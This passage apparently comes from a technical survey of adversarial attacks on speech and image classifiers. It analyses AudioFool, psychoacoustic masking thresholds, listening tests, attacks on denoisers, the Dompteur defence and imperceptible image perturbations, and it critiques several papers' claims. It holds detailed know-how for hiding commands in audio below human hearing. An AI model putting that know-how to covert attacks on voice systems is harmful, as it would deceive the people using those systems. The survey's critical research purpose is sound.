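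For a linear model, such reversals cancel the attack on average. In the earlier example, the score was 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₄. The pattern ½(1, 1, −1, −1), repeated every four samples, raises that score by 2 in its original position and changes it by 0, −2 and 0 after shifts of one, two and three samples. The average change is zero, as it is for any repeating pattern whose samples add up to zero. An attack that works at most delays must therefore exploit nonlinear parts of the network that respond to a pattern wherever it falls. Li and colleagues point to the layers that combine information from the whole recording before the final decision.

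Repeating the pattern guarantees that the strength of each tone stays constant, because any 240 consecutive samples have the same Fourier magnitudes, wherever they begin. This holds whatever the phases are. Setting the phases to zero only reduces the number of free parameters from 240 to 121.

Constant magnitudes would be enough if the recogniser received the perturbation by itself, but it receives the sum of perturbation and speech. If X and D are their Fourier coefficients at one frequency, the strength of the sum is given by

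|X + D|² = |X|² + |D|² + 2|X||D| cos φ

The phase difference φ changes with the delay. If the perturbation has 0.4 times the amplitude of the speech at some frequency, the sum can have anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4 times the amplitude of the speech alone. The delay stops mattering only where the speech is silent or much weaker than the perturbation. Loud perturbations should therefore be less sensitive to timing than quiet ones, whatever basis the attacker uses.

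Li and colleagues describe an earlier attack on speaker recognition that also repeated a short noise pattern to cover the whole recording, and they count it among the attacks that still need synchronisation.

### Opposite results on two recognisers

Fakih and colleagues tested their method on SpeechCommands, a public collection of one-second recordings of single words. They trained two networks to classify each recording as one of 35 words or background noise. AudioNet works on the raw samples. SpecCRNN converts the sound into features based on its power spectrum, then uses a recurrent layer to follow them over time. AudioNet classified 92.28% of clean test recordings correctly, and SpecCRNN 92.68%.

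The perturbations were universal, meaning one perturbation has to work on every recording. In each round, the attack takes recordings that the network still classifies as before, finds a small perturbation for each, and averages the successful ones. It adds this average to the running perturbation with some momentum from earlier rounds, then scales the result down to the power limit. The fooling rate is the share of recordings whose classification changes.

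| Computed on | Form of the perturbation | Fooling rate on AudioNet | Fooling rate on SpecCRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioNet | Waveform | 73% | 60% |
| AudioNet | Frequency | 95.7% | 51% |
| SpecCRNN | Waveform | 78% | 74% |
| SpecCRNN | Frequency | 95.4% | 53% |

Building the perturbation from frequencies gained 17 to 23 points on AudioNet and lost 9 to 21 points on SpecCRNN. The perturbation in the last row fooled AudioNet far more often than the network it was meant for. Fakih and colleagues' own figures contradict their conclusion that the attacks perform similarly on both networks and that later experiments can use either one. The high rates on AudioNet may be due more to a weakness of that network than to a strength of the method.

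The results on SpecCRNN may be poor because a repeated pattern adds the same spectrum at every moment, like a hum. A network that follows changes over time may learn to ignore a steady sound. A waveform attack can add different frequencies at different moments, which gives it more ways to imitate speech.

*Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain* (Tian, Long and colleagues, 2025) also found that input format matters when attacking classifiers of city sounds. Perturbations computed on a network that takes waveforms succeeded 96.0% of the time against waveform input and 19.0% against spectrograms, which chart the strength of each frequency over time. Perturbations computed on a network that takes spectrograms succeeded 88.6% of the time against spectrograms and 23.7% against waveforms. "Frequency domain" in the title refers to the network's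 input, whereas in AudioFool it refers to the space the attacker searches.

The fooling rates are also hard to interpret because Fakih and colleagues report neither a comparison with random noise nor the loudness at which they measured these rates. Gong and colleagues tested a different network trained on SpeechCommands. Their perturbation caused a 78% error rate when played in a real room, and random noise of the same magnitude caused 48%. The 51% and 53% that Fakih and colleagues report on SpecCRNN might therefore be little higher than random noise would produce.

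### The shift test

Fakih and colleagues tested timing directly by rotating 100 perturbations of each kind by up to several thousand samples. They report that those built in the frequency domain were more robust on average. The differences were small. The vertical axis of their plot runs only from 0.65 to 0.72, so the average for either kind varied by no more than seven percentage points across the shifts.

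The plot is also ambiguous because its axis is labelled accuracy but its caption describes a fooling rate, so a higher curve could mean either a weaker or a stronger attack. Accuracy seems more likely, since the paper's other plots with that label cover nearly the same range. If so, the recogniser was still right about two-thirds of the time.

The published algorithm does not draw random shifts. If the waveform attacks were trained without them, timing already had almost no effect on those attacks, so repetition could do little to reduce it. A more informative test would compare AudioFool with a perturbation trained on random delays, at the same loudness and on the same network.

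### How loud the perturbation has to be

The advantage of frequency-built perturbations on AudioNet depended on the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the speech relative to that of the perturbation. Fakih and colleagues found that the advantage was largest at 7.29 decibels in software (20.2 points) and at 7.78 decibels in the over-the-air condition (12.7 points). Below 4 decibels, both kinds of perturbation drowned out the speech, and above 15 decibels they performed about equally well.

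At 7 to 8 decibels, the speech has only five to six times the power of the perturbation, so a listener would very probably hear the perturbation. A pattern that repeats 33 times a second would sound like a steady buzz unless the speech masked it, which depends on the masking threshold at each frequency. Fakih and colleagues suggest that an attacker could design the perturbation to be imperceptible, but they report no listening test. Their method's advantage disappears as the perturbation gets quieter.

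The paper's decibel figures may be misstated, because its pseudocode multiplies the average L2 length of the speech by 10^(−SNR/10), which is the conversion for power, not length. If the experiments did the same, a reported 7.5 decibels would be 15 by the usual definition. The perturbation would then be much quieter, though probably still audible in a quiet room.

The over-the-air result of 12.7 points may describe perturbations that Fakih and colleagues scaled and added in software, not sounds that a loudspeaker played at each level. They recorded speech through the air in a quiet suburb and a busy university space, with a loudspeaker playing an earlier perturbation during half of the recordings. They then retrained the networks on the recordings without a perturbation until accuracy recovered. They use "OTA" (over the air) for both the recordings and the retrained networks, so the label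 doesn't show how the perturbations were delivered in the test.

Li and colleagues measured loudness in the room. One person spoke commands at 60 to 62 decibels, in a room with background noise of 41 to 43, while a loudspeaker played the perturbation:

| Perturbation level | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 60 dB | 50 of 50 |
| 55 dB | 50 of 50 |
| 50 dB | 47 of 50 |
| 45 dB | 32 of 50 |

These perturbations were also audible. Li and colleagues added a penalty that kept each one close to a recording of birdsong, rather than trying to hide it below the speech.

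### Is the frequency domain easier to search?

Fakih and colleagues found that attacks built in the frequency domain became effective in the first round, while waveform attacks needed five or more rounds to reach the same level. They conclude that the frequency domain is inherently more efficient to search. But a full orthonormal change of basis leaves every L2 gradient step unchanged, so using Fourier waves cannot by itself explain the difference. AudioFool uses only part of the basis, since it removes all the sine waves and, when it repeats a short pattern, most of the frequencies.

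The attack's inner step shows what this confinement does. For each recording, AudioFool uses DeepFool, which takes the smallest step that would work if the network were linear. With a remaining margin m and its gradient w, this step on the waveform is −m·w/‖w‖². With an evenly scaled set of allowed waves, the step becomes

−m · Pw/‖Pw‖²

where P removes everything outside the allowed patterns. A common scale factor on the Fourier coefficients cancels out. (The standard inverse transform scales the flat wave and the fastest wave differently from the rest, which has only a small effect.)

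For a 240-sample period, P averages the slopes of samples spaced 240 apart, in groups of about 33, then averages the result with its mirror image. Details specific to one recording tend to cancel, and slopes that many recordings share remain. This should help find one perturbation that works on all the recordings, and most of the help would come from repetition.

In *Enkidu*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2025) also argue that repetition speeds up the search. Their system adds a repeated perturbation to voice recordings to prevent voice cloning. They say the search converges sooner because the pattern collects a gradient from each use, which makes its total gradient larger. A repeated waveform would collect gradients in the same way. The gradient's size alone should also matter little, because they use Adam, which largely cancels it out.

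Every perturbation that AudioFool's map produces is also a waveform, and the power limit is the same for both kinds of attack. The best waveform perturbation must therefore be at least as strong as the best frequency-built one on the recordings used for the search. The waveform attacks scored lower on AudioNet, so their search must have stopped at a poor solution or fitted its training recordings too closely. More rounds or more recordings might have closed the gap.

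Fakih and colleagues support their explanation with two measurements. The first is the angle between successive changes in the search direction. In the frequency domain it was below one degree from the start, while waveform searches took about 20 rounds to get below two degrees. A small angle means the search moves in a nearly straight line, but it doesn't guarantee an effective attack. On SpecCRNN, the frequency search ended with a fooling rate of 53%, compared with 74% for the waveform search.

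For the second measurement, Fakih and colleagues mixed three finished perturbations in varying proportions and plotted the network's accuracy for each mixture. The frequency plot had fewer and wider valleys. Each plot covers a three-dimensional slice of a far larger space, and only around attacks that had already succeeded. The mixing formula keeps the power constant only if the three perturbations are mutually perpendicular. The researchers do not report whether this holds, so some of the valleys could be places where the mixture is louder.

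### Later attacks

Later researchers have continued to train on random shifts, even where they also use repetition. Feng and colleagues work on a spectrogram made of short overlapping frames and repeat a tile of 120 frames along it:

S̃[m] = S[m] + δ[m mod 120]

The paper presents a proof that shifts in time don't affect the protection. In the proof, the tile moves with the speech, but in the formula it stays in place. If the speech starts 60 frames later, each part of it lines up with the opposite half of the tile. When the speech moves and the tile doesn't, the claim holds only for shifts of whole tiles, the same limit that applies to AudioFool. The claim also holds when someone shifts a finished recording, because the speech and the perturbation are already mixed.

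Feng and colleagues shift the tile randomly during training. In their results, shorter periods did not consistently protect voices better. Tiles of 30 frames worked well, tiles of 60 to 120 frames did worse, and tiles of 240 to 300 frames did better again.

*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) avoids overlap between the perturbation and the speech by playing about one second of sound before the speech begins. Liu and colleagues call this "truly synchronization-free", but during training they pad the sound on each side with a random length of silence, up to two seconds, so its tolerance to timing also comes from sampling. The attack works on systems that transcribe whole sentences, a harder task than AudioFool's single words. It replaced the entire transcript with the attacker's sentence 93.4% of the time on average in software and 89.5% of the time over the air. Liu and colleagues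 list AdvPulse among earlier attacks that need no synchronisation, but do not include AudioFool in the comparison.

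## Can a perturbation be guaranteed inaudible?

An attacker can guarantee that a perturbation stays below a computed masking threshold, the level under which louder sounds should hide it from listeners, but not that nobody will hear it. The threshold comes from a model of average hearing, and in several listening tests people noticed perturbations that researchers had fitted to it. A loudspeaker and a room also change the sound after the calculation.

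### Computing a masking threshold

A loud sound makes quieter sounds harder to hear if they are close to it in frequency or occur within a fraction of a second of it. This effect is called masking, and MP3 compression saves space by discarding the sounds it hides. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives a full calculation for masking between frequencies.

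It starts with a short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the recording into overlapping windows and takes the Fourier transform of each. The windows last 128 milliseconds and start 32 milliseconds apart. It then converts the power at each frequency to decibels and shifts the scale so that the strongest frequency is at 96 dB.

The next step is to find the maskers, the frequencies strong enough to hide others. A masker must be a local peak, lie above the threshold of hearing in silence, and be the strongest frequency within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands based on how finely the ear separates frequencies. Near 1,000 Hz, one Bark is about 160 Hz wide. The threshold in silence is about −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive, and 23 dB at 100 Hz.

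A masker of level P at position b on the Bark scale hides sounds at its own frequency up to

P − 6.025 − 0.275b

decibels. Towards lower frequencies, this limit falls by 27 dB per Bark. Towards higher frequencies it falls more slowly if the masker is louder than 40 dB, by 27 − 0.37(P − 40) dB per Bark. The last step converts the limits from all maskers, and the threshold in silence, back to power and adds them up. For a single 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, the formulas give:

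| Frequency | Limit from the tone | Threshold in silence | Combined threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | −50 dB | 6 dB | 6 dB |
| 850 Hz (one Bark lower) | 25 dB | 4 dB | 25 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 52 dB | 3 dB | 52 dB |
| 1,170 Hz (one Bark higher) | 32 dB | 3 dB | 32 dB |
| 2,000 Hz | −38 dB | 0 dB | 0 dB |

Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone. Noise-like sounds hide more than tones do, so this simplification makes the curve stricter.

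### Keeping the spectrum under the curve

Choosing a basis cannot by itself keep a perturbation under the curve, just as it cannot enforce a limit on single samples. The attacker has to limit the perturbation separately in every window and at every frequency.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, limit the gradient instead of the perturbation. They subtract the perturbation's level from the threshold to get the remaining room, add a tolerance λ, set negative results to zero, and rescale everything to between 0 and 1. They multiply the gradient by these numbers, so the search makes the largest changes where there is most room. The method doesn't impose a hard limit, because changes leak into neighbouring frequencies, and it has no penalty to pull the perturbation back once it has crossed the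 threshold.

Qin and colleagues penalize the average number of decibels by which the perturbation exceeds the threshold. They raise the penalty's weight by a fifth when a check finds that the attack works and lower it by a fifth when a less frequent check finds that it fails. The final perturbation can still exceed the threshold. Similar penalties are still used, for example in *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which adds perturbations to voice recordings to prevent voice cloning.

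A hard limit appears in Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* After each gradient step, they multiply every value D of the perturbation's short-time Fourier transform by

min(1, 10^((threshold − level of D)/20)),

which halves a value that is 6 dB over the curve and keeps its phase. This clipping worked better in their tests than a method related to Qin and colleagues' adaptive penalty.

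Clipped perturbations meet the limit only approximately, although Schwarzer and colleagues state that every one meets it. Overlapping windows make the transform a frame, not a basis, so the clipped values are usually not the transform of any signal. When they are converted to a waveform and the waveform is transformed again, some values can exceed the curve. Scaling down the whole perturbation fixes this exactly, as it does for pixel limits.

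### What listeners heard in the early attacks

Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, a widely used speech recogniser, by feeding it altered files directly. Their best success rate was 98%, for speech with a tolerance of 40 dB, which lets the search keep adding to the perturbation until its amplitude is a hundred times the threshold. With no tolerance and 1,000 iterations, the word error rate relative to the attacker's sentence was 129%, against 5% with the 40 dB tolerance. (Extra words can push the rate above 100%.)

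In the first listening test, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings with almost the same error rates, 12.59% and 12.61%, and nobody understood the hidden command. In a second test, people compared the sound quality and usually rated the originals higher. The perturbations therefore left the speech intelligible but were often audible.

Qin and colleagues made the recogniser Lingvo produce their chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings they tried. They then recruited 80 people online and gave each one of three tests, with these results:

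| Response | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masking attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Chose the original as more natural | 50% expected by chance | 82% | 66% |
| Judged a recording identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Listeners found the masking attack hard to notice without the original for comparison, but those who had both versions could often tell them apart. Testing without the original is probably more realistic, since a victim rarely has both.

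A more detailed hearing model did not make perturbations reliably inaudible. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) used a model that distinguished tonal from noise-like maskers, but they still used a penalty. Their 25 listeners judged 36% of the altered recordings clean, compared with 82% of the originals, and picked out the original from a pair 80% of the time. They attacked a different recogniser, so the gap between their results and Qin and colleagues' may have causes other than the hearing model.

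Their study does show that a norm measures audibility poorly. The masking attack's perturbations had roughly 37 times the power of those from an attack that minimised the L2 norm, yet listeners judged only 14% of the L2 attack's recordings clean. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) also warns that perturbations within the same budget can be inaudible in masked bands and obvious elsewhere.

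### Attacks on speech denoisers

Denoising models remove background noise from speech, for instance in video calls. Schwarzer and colleagues attacked four models with public weights: Demucs, Full-SubNet+, FRCRN and MP-SENet. They used the models' gradients to lower the output's STOI, a computed score of intelligibility, so that the models would turn clear speech into gibberish.

They made three changes to the usual masking threshold. They converted recordings to absolute sound levels instead of setting the strongest frequency to 96 dB. They added masking over time, in which a sound hides others at the same frequency for up to 100 milliseconds after it and 20 milliseconds before it. They also lowered the threshold by 12 dB, to a quarter of the amplitude, because people in earlier studies had heard perturbations designed to stay under it. On one recording, an attack without masking over time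 needed a threshold 3.6 dB higher to be as effective.

Without an attack, the models slightly improved the speech. Under attack, the output's STOI was 0.99 to 1.25 below the input's for three of the models, on a scale from −1 to 1. The attack worked even when there was almost no background noise to mask the perturbation. The drop was only 0.49 for Full-SubNet+, which Schwarzer and colleagues attribute to gradients that often grew beyond 10³⁰ and disrupted the search. A different search method might still find an effective attack on this model.

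The listening study excluded Full-SubNet+ and used a curve lowered by 16 dB. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers each transcribed 18 five-second clips. They understood the altered recordings reasonably well, but almost nothing of the denoisers' output from those recordings. At 95% confidence, word accuracy on that output was at least 45 percentage points lower than on either the altered recordings or the denoisers' normal output.

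The same people then took an ABX test, in which a listener hears recordings A and B and decides which matches a third, X. Over 12 pairs, they were right 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied substantially between people and between recordings. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 47.8%, so the average was not significantly above chance.

This is encouraging for an attacker but falls well short of showing that the perturbations were inaudible. If listeners answered correctly whenever they heard a difference and otherwise guessed, a score of 59% would mean that they heard a difference in 18% of trials. The significance test was also cautious because it accounted for repeated listeners and recordings, and Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that a less conservative test might have found a significant effect. An average can also hide a few listeners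 who hear the perturbation reliably.

Staying under the lowered curve restricted what the attack could do:

- Targeted attacks, which try to make the denoiser output a chosen sentence, reached STOI scores above 0.5 for that sentence. Listeners could make out at most a faint robotic hint of it.
- A single perturbation for many sentences has to stay under the lowest of all their thresholds, and it reduced quality only slightly.
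- Perturbations computed on one model did not transfer to the others, which went on improving the speech. Even between versions of Demucs, with the curve back at its usual height, transfer caused only minor damage.

Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, had more success with targeted attacks, but under a much looser limit. They scaled the gradient as Schönherr and colleagues had done and added an L2 budget. With a tolerance of 20 dB, a denoiser's output had a word error rate of about 20% measured against the attacker's sentence, compared with 137% with no tolerance. A diffusion model, which removes noise in many partly random steps, was harder to attack, with an error rate of 80%, also at 20 dB.

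### Volume, rooms and loudspeakers

Even for an average listener, the threshold depends on the volume. Suppose a recording has a 90 dB masker near 1,000 Hz, and the attacker places a perturbation one Bark higher, exactly at the 73 dB threshold given by Qin and colleagues' formulas. If the listener turns the volume down by 30 dB, the masker falls to 60 dB and the perturbation to 43 dB. The threshold falls further, to 32 dB, because a quieter masker hides less of the frequency range above it. The perturbation is then 11 dB above the threshold.

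A room can also make an inaudible perturbation audible, because it changes the levels of different frequencies by different amounts. Qin and colleagues argue that echoes barely matter because the room multiplies the speech and the perturbation by the same factor at each frequency, but the masker and the perturbation are often at different frequencies. If a room weakens the 60 dB tone in the table by 5 dB and strengthens a perturbation one Bark higher by 5 dB, a perturbation that was exactly at the threshold ends up about 12 dB above it. If the attacker plays the perturbation from a separate loudspeaker, as AudioFool assumes, it takes a different path from the speech, so the factors can differ even at the same frequency.

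Schwarzer and colleagues applied their limit to the perturbation after a simulated room had added echoes. Direct clipping no longer works in that setting, so they searched for a perturbation that would meet the limit with the echoes included. They had to raise the limit by 6 dB, which produced slight crackling, and the attack still worked on every model except Full-SubNet+. They note that their simulation leaves out loudspeaker distortion, automatic volume control and audio compression. Qin and colleagues' attack succeeded about half the time in simulated rooms, and listeners heard noise in 83% of the altered recordings and 6% of the clean ones.

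Attacks have been even harder to carry out through real loudspeakers. Ettenhofer and colleagues' attack for rooms had a word error rate of 26% in simulation and 97% when a loudspeaker played it half a metre from the microphone. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, played attacks from a portable loudspeaker to a laptop. The best one succeeded in 4 of 10 playbacks, and people still heard it as noise.

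Protopopov was surprised to find that the masking penalty made attacks more reliable, as the same set-up never succeeded without it. The search ran for 11.5 hours with the penalty and one hour without it, so the extra computation may explain some of the improvement. The number of iterations grew exponentially with the penalty's weight, and he stopped before reaching a perturbation that people could not hear.

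### Removing what people cannot hear

A defender can use the same curve to discard inaudible sounds before they reach the recogniser. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) zeroed every short-time Fourier transform value below the masking threshold plus a margin Φ, removed frequencies outside 200–7,000 Hz, and retrained Kaldi on the filtered speech. The original masking attack then failed every time.

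They next tested an attacker who knows about the filter and includes it in the gradient calculation. The attacker tried to turn 50 recordings into "send secret financial report":

| Defence | Successful attacks | Speech level relative to perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None, attack without masking | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| None, attack with masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Φ = 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
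| Φ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Φ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Φ = 14 dB | 0 of 50 | no successes |

The adapted attack always worked at Φ = 0, where the filter removes only what the model classes as inaudible. Its perturbations were about 5 dB louder than those of the masking attack on the unprotected recogniser. One reason may be that the filter can't remove an inaudible change to an audible sound. In the earlier example, a 40 dB perturbation at 1,000 Hz is 12 dB below the threshold. The tone and the perturbation together still have a level of about 60 dB, so the filter keeps both.

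The defence became strong only when it also removed sounds well above the threshold. Eisenhofer and colleagues' headline figure, an average increase of 24.33 dB in the perturbation, is based on the two attacks that succeeded at Φ = 12. Recognition of ordinary speech also got worse. The word error rate was 5.90% for unmodified Kaldi, 5.55% with the frequency limits alone, and 7.83% with Φ = 14 added.

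An attacker who adapts to the defense therefore makes the perturbation noticeable before the attacks start to fail. In an online listening test with 355 people, participants easily distinguished the attacks on Dompteur from both clean recordings and masking attacks on the unprotected system. The choice of recording also matters. When the attacker hid the command in music and Φ was 0, all 50 attacks worked with the perturbation 26 dB below the music.

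### Plausible filters

An attacker's change may not need to be inaudible if listeners would attribute it to a different microphone or room. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman et al., 2026) uses band-pass filters as perturbations. The perturbation multiplies each frequency band of a spectrogram by a gain that stays constant throughout the recording, as an equaliser does. The paper's version of PGD sums the gradients in each band over time, moves the gain up or down by a fixed step, and clips it to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The search has 64 or 128 parameters, depending on the model.

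This construction guarantees that silence stays silent and that the perturbation adds no new rhythm. Even for small ε, the filters greatly reduced the accuracy of two classifiers on environmental sounds, spoken words and musical instruments. The gradient search beat random filters in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

Limiting the gains does not guarantee that the result sounds like a real device. Neighbouring bands can have gains at opposite limits, whereas a microphone's response usually changes more gradually. Dettmer and colleagues suggest restricting the search to filters modelled on actual devices and rooms. They find their own examples hard to notice at small ε and recommend testing this with a listening study. Training on filtered examples made the classifiers much more resistant, but it took up to ten times as long and gave less protection against filters stronger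 than those used in training.

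## Can a perturbation be guaranteed invisible in an image?

An attacker can guarantee that the strength of each frequency in a perturbation stays below a limit computed from a model of human vision, but cannot guarantee that the perturbation will be invisible to people. The limit depends on the screen, the viewing distance and the surrounding image, and changes that are invisible one at a time can be visible together. Most researchers who built such attacks judged visibility by computed scores or by looking at examples themselves, without testing other viewers. A computer may also easily detect a perturbation that nobody can see.

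### How visibility depends on frequency

A limit on pixel changes is the same for all patterns, but the eye is most sensitive to patterns of medium width. Researchers describe width in cycles per degree, the number of times a pattern repeats within one degree of the viewer's visual field. At a distance of 60 cm, one degree covers about a centimetre of the screen. The smallest change that people notice is called the just-noticeable difference.

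Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, estimate this difference for each of the 64 DCT patterns on a block of 8 by 8 pixels, the block size that JPEG uses. For a horizontal or vertical wave of frequency f, the smallest visible change in brightness, T, follows

log T = log 0.93 + 2.9 (log f − log 5.4)²

with logarithms to base ten. The constants apply to one particular screen showing mid-grey, with 33 pixels per degree. T is lowest at 5.4 cycles per degree and rises for both broader and finer waves. Diagonal patterns are harder to see, which raises T by up to 43%.

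Take the pattern with one and a half waves across the block and no variation from top to bottom. Its frequency is 6.2 cycles per degree, so T is 0.95 candelas per square metre. As a DCT coefficient, this is

255 · 0.95 / (2 · √(1/8) · √(2/8) · 175) ≈ 3.9

where 175 is the screen's brightness range and the square roots are the scaling factors of the two cosine waves that make up the pattern. The pattern's largest entry is 0.17, so a coefficient of 3.9 changes each pixel by at most 0.7 grey levels. The same calculation for other patterns gives:

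| Waves across the block | Waves down the block | Cycles per degree | Largest pixel change at the threshold | An 8-level change, relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 levels | 3.8 times |
| 1½ | 0 | 6.2 | 0.7 levels | 12 times |
| 3½ | 0 | 14.4 | 2.2 levels | 3.7 times |
| 3½ | 3½ | 20.4 | 8.3 levels | 0.97 times |

All four perturbations in the last column are at the L∞ limit of 8/255. Under the model, one is twelve times as strong as it must be to be visible, and another is slightly too weak to see.

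These thresholds change with the viewer's distance, as masking thresholds for sound change with volume. If the viewer moves from 60 cm to 30 cm or doubles the size of the image, the finest pattern in the table drops from 20 to 10 cycles per degree. By the same formulas, its threshold falls from 8.3 grey levels to 1.5, so a perturbation at the old threshold is more than five times the new one.

Visibility also depends on what is already in the image. *Perception Improvement for Free* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) uses a model that limits the change to each pixel according to brightness and texture. The brightness limit is 17 grey levels on black, 6 on white and about 3 just above mid-grey. Texture hides changes, so the model checks for strong local differences in four directions and allows larger changes where it finds them. Because the two effects overlap, the model adds the two limits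 and subtracts 30% of the smaller one. With limits of 4 for brightness and 10 for texture, a pixel may change by 12.8 levels.

### Limits on each coefficient

JPEG compression exploits the eye's uneven sensitivity. It divides each DCT coefficient by an entry in a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number, which a program that opens the file multiplies by the same entry. The entries are generally larger for finer patterns. Rounding moves a coefficient by at most half its entry, so an entry of 7.8 would keep errors in the example pattern within 3.9.

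For every pattern, Deng and Karam double the vision model's threshold for a just noticeable change. They therefore allow the perturbation itself to reach 7.8 for this pattern and 68.8 for the finest diagonal pattern, where it can change a pixel by about 16.5 grey levels. The attack enforces these limits exactly by cutting back any coefficient that exceeds its limit, but the perturbation can still exceed the model's thresholds.

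The original thresholds wouldn't guarantee invisibility either, because the formula treats each pattern separately. An orthonormal basis preserves L2 length, so if all 64 coefficients in a block were at their undoubled thresholds, the typical pixel would change by about 12 grey levels. An attacker would also need a limit on the combined effect and a model of how the eye adds up many faint patterns.

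Deng and Karam trained a universal perturbation on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes, and tested it on 50,000 others. Against ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the results were:

| Perturbation | Share of predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Pixel limit of 10 grey levels | 84.2% |
| Middle frequencies only | 84.9% |
| Middle and high frequencies | 91.7% |
| All frequencies | 93.6% |

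The researchers looked at example images and found the perturbation with middle and high frequencies nearly imperceptible and the one with all frequencies about as noticeable as the pixel-limited one. They did not test other viewers or report a quality score. Because the same perturbation has to work on every image, it cannot be hidden in texture, which is in a different place in each photograph.

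Wang and colleagues compute separate limits for each image, which take into account both the frequency of a pattern and the contents of its block. The attack calculates the gradient with respect to the DCT coefficients, multiplies each slope by that coefficient's limit, and takes a step:

X ← X + β · (limit × slope)

The researchers' stated problem requires every change to stay within its limit, but their algorithm has no step that enforces this. The limits only make some coefficients move faster than others, and the researchers tuned β until the attack succeeded about as often as the attack they compared it with. Their pixel version uses the sign of the gradient, so no pixel changes by more than a fixed multiple of its limit, which was between 2.2 and 2.35.

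They computed perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet photographs on one network and tested them on six others. Ten volunteers then saw each attacked image next to the original for two seconds and rated its quality from 1 to 5. With the strongest of three underlying attacks, the results were:

| Method | Average success | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Same limit for every pixel | 49.5% | 2.15 |
| Separate limit for each pixel | 50.3% | 3.15 |
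| Steps scaled by DCT limits | 50.5% | 3.58 |

Scaling the steps clearly improved the images without reducing average success. But a rating of 4 meant "slight perceptual distortion", so on average, volunteers still noticed the changes. Wang and colleagues describe the images as almost imperceptible, which corresponds to a 5 on their scale.

### Removing detail

*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turned JPEG's rounding step into an attack. The attack splits an image into 8 by 8 blocks, takes the DCT of each, and searches for a quantisation table that makes the classifier fail. Every table entry starts at 1, and each step raises or lowers it by 1 according to the sign of the gradient. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during the search until it is almost a staircase. The attack succeeded 97.2% of the time with this curve,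 compared with 5% with ordinary rounding.

Duan and colleagues changed ResNet-50's classification of 98.55% of 2,000 ImageNet photographs with table entries limited to about 20, and of all of them with a limit of about 100. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class succeeded on 97.20% and 99.95% of images at the same limits. Their images also scored better than those of PGD on LPIPS, a quality measure that compares two images using a neural network's internal features.

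The construction guarantees two things before the final pixel rounding. A coefficient of zero stays at zero, so the attack adds no fine pattern to a completely flat block. Rounding a coefficient moves it by at most half its table entry, so no coefficient changes by more than about 10 under the smaller limit or 50 under the larger one. On the example pattern, changes of those sizes would be about 2.6 and 13 times Deng and Karam's threshold. The attack applies the same limit to all frequencies, although the eye's sensitivity to them varies widely.

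The word "removing" is only partly accurate, because rounding can also strengthen a pattern. With a table entry of 20, a coefficient of 9 becomes 0, but a coefficient of 12 becomes 20. Rounding also changes the average brightness of each block, by up to 6 grey levels under the larger limit. Neighbouring blocks can shift in opposite directions, which makes their borders visible. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports such artefacts in AdvDrop images.

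### Fine detail or smooth changes

Researchers have tried to hide perturbations in two opposite ways. Some put the perturbation into fine detail, which the eye has trouble seeing. Others remove the perturbation's fine detail, which looks like noise.

*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) takes the first approach with an attack called SSAH. One round of the Haar wavelet transform separates the average of each 2 by 2 square of pixels from the differences within it. SSAH penalises changes to the averages, which pushes the perturbation into the differences. To fool the classifier, SSAH makes the network's internal representation of the image less like that of the original and more like that of a very different image.

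On ImageNet, SSAH changed ResNet-50's answer for 98.01% of images. Its penalty on changes to the coarse part of the image reduced the average change there from 1.05 to 0.06, and lowered the success rate by only about half a percentage point. An attacker could keep the coarse part exactly the same by fixing its coefficients and searching over the other three quarters. The average of each 2 by 2 square would then stay the same until the image was clipped or rounded. But this wouldn't guarantee that the change is invisible, because a checkerboard that preserves these averages is easy to see on a blue sky, though not on gravel.

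Luo and colleagues judged quality mainly by FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images as a neural network represents them. Lower scores are better. SSAH scored 3.90, compared with 12.14 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Most of this gain came from parts of SSAH other than the wavelet penalty, since the same attack without the penalty scored 4.63.

The second approach appears in Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*. Their perturbation should be smooth where the image is smooth, but may change sharply at edges. The attack links neighbouring pixels, with stronger links between similar colours, and spreads the perturbation along the links. If W holds the scaled link strengths and z is the list of free parameters, the smoothed perturbation is, up to a rescaling of each pixel,

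δ = (1 − α)(I − αW)⁻¹ z

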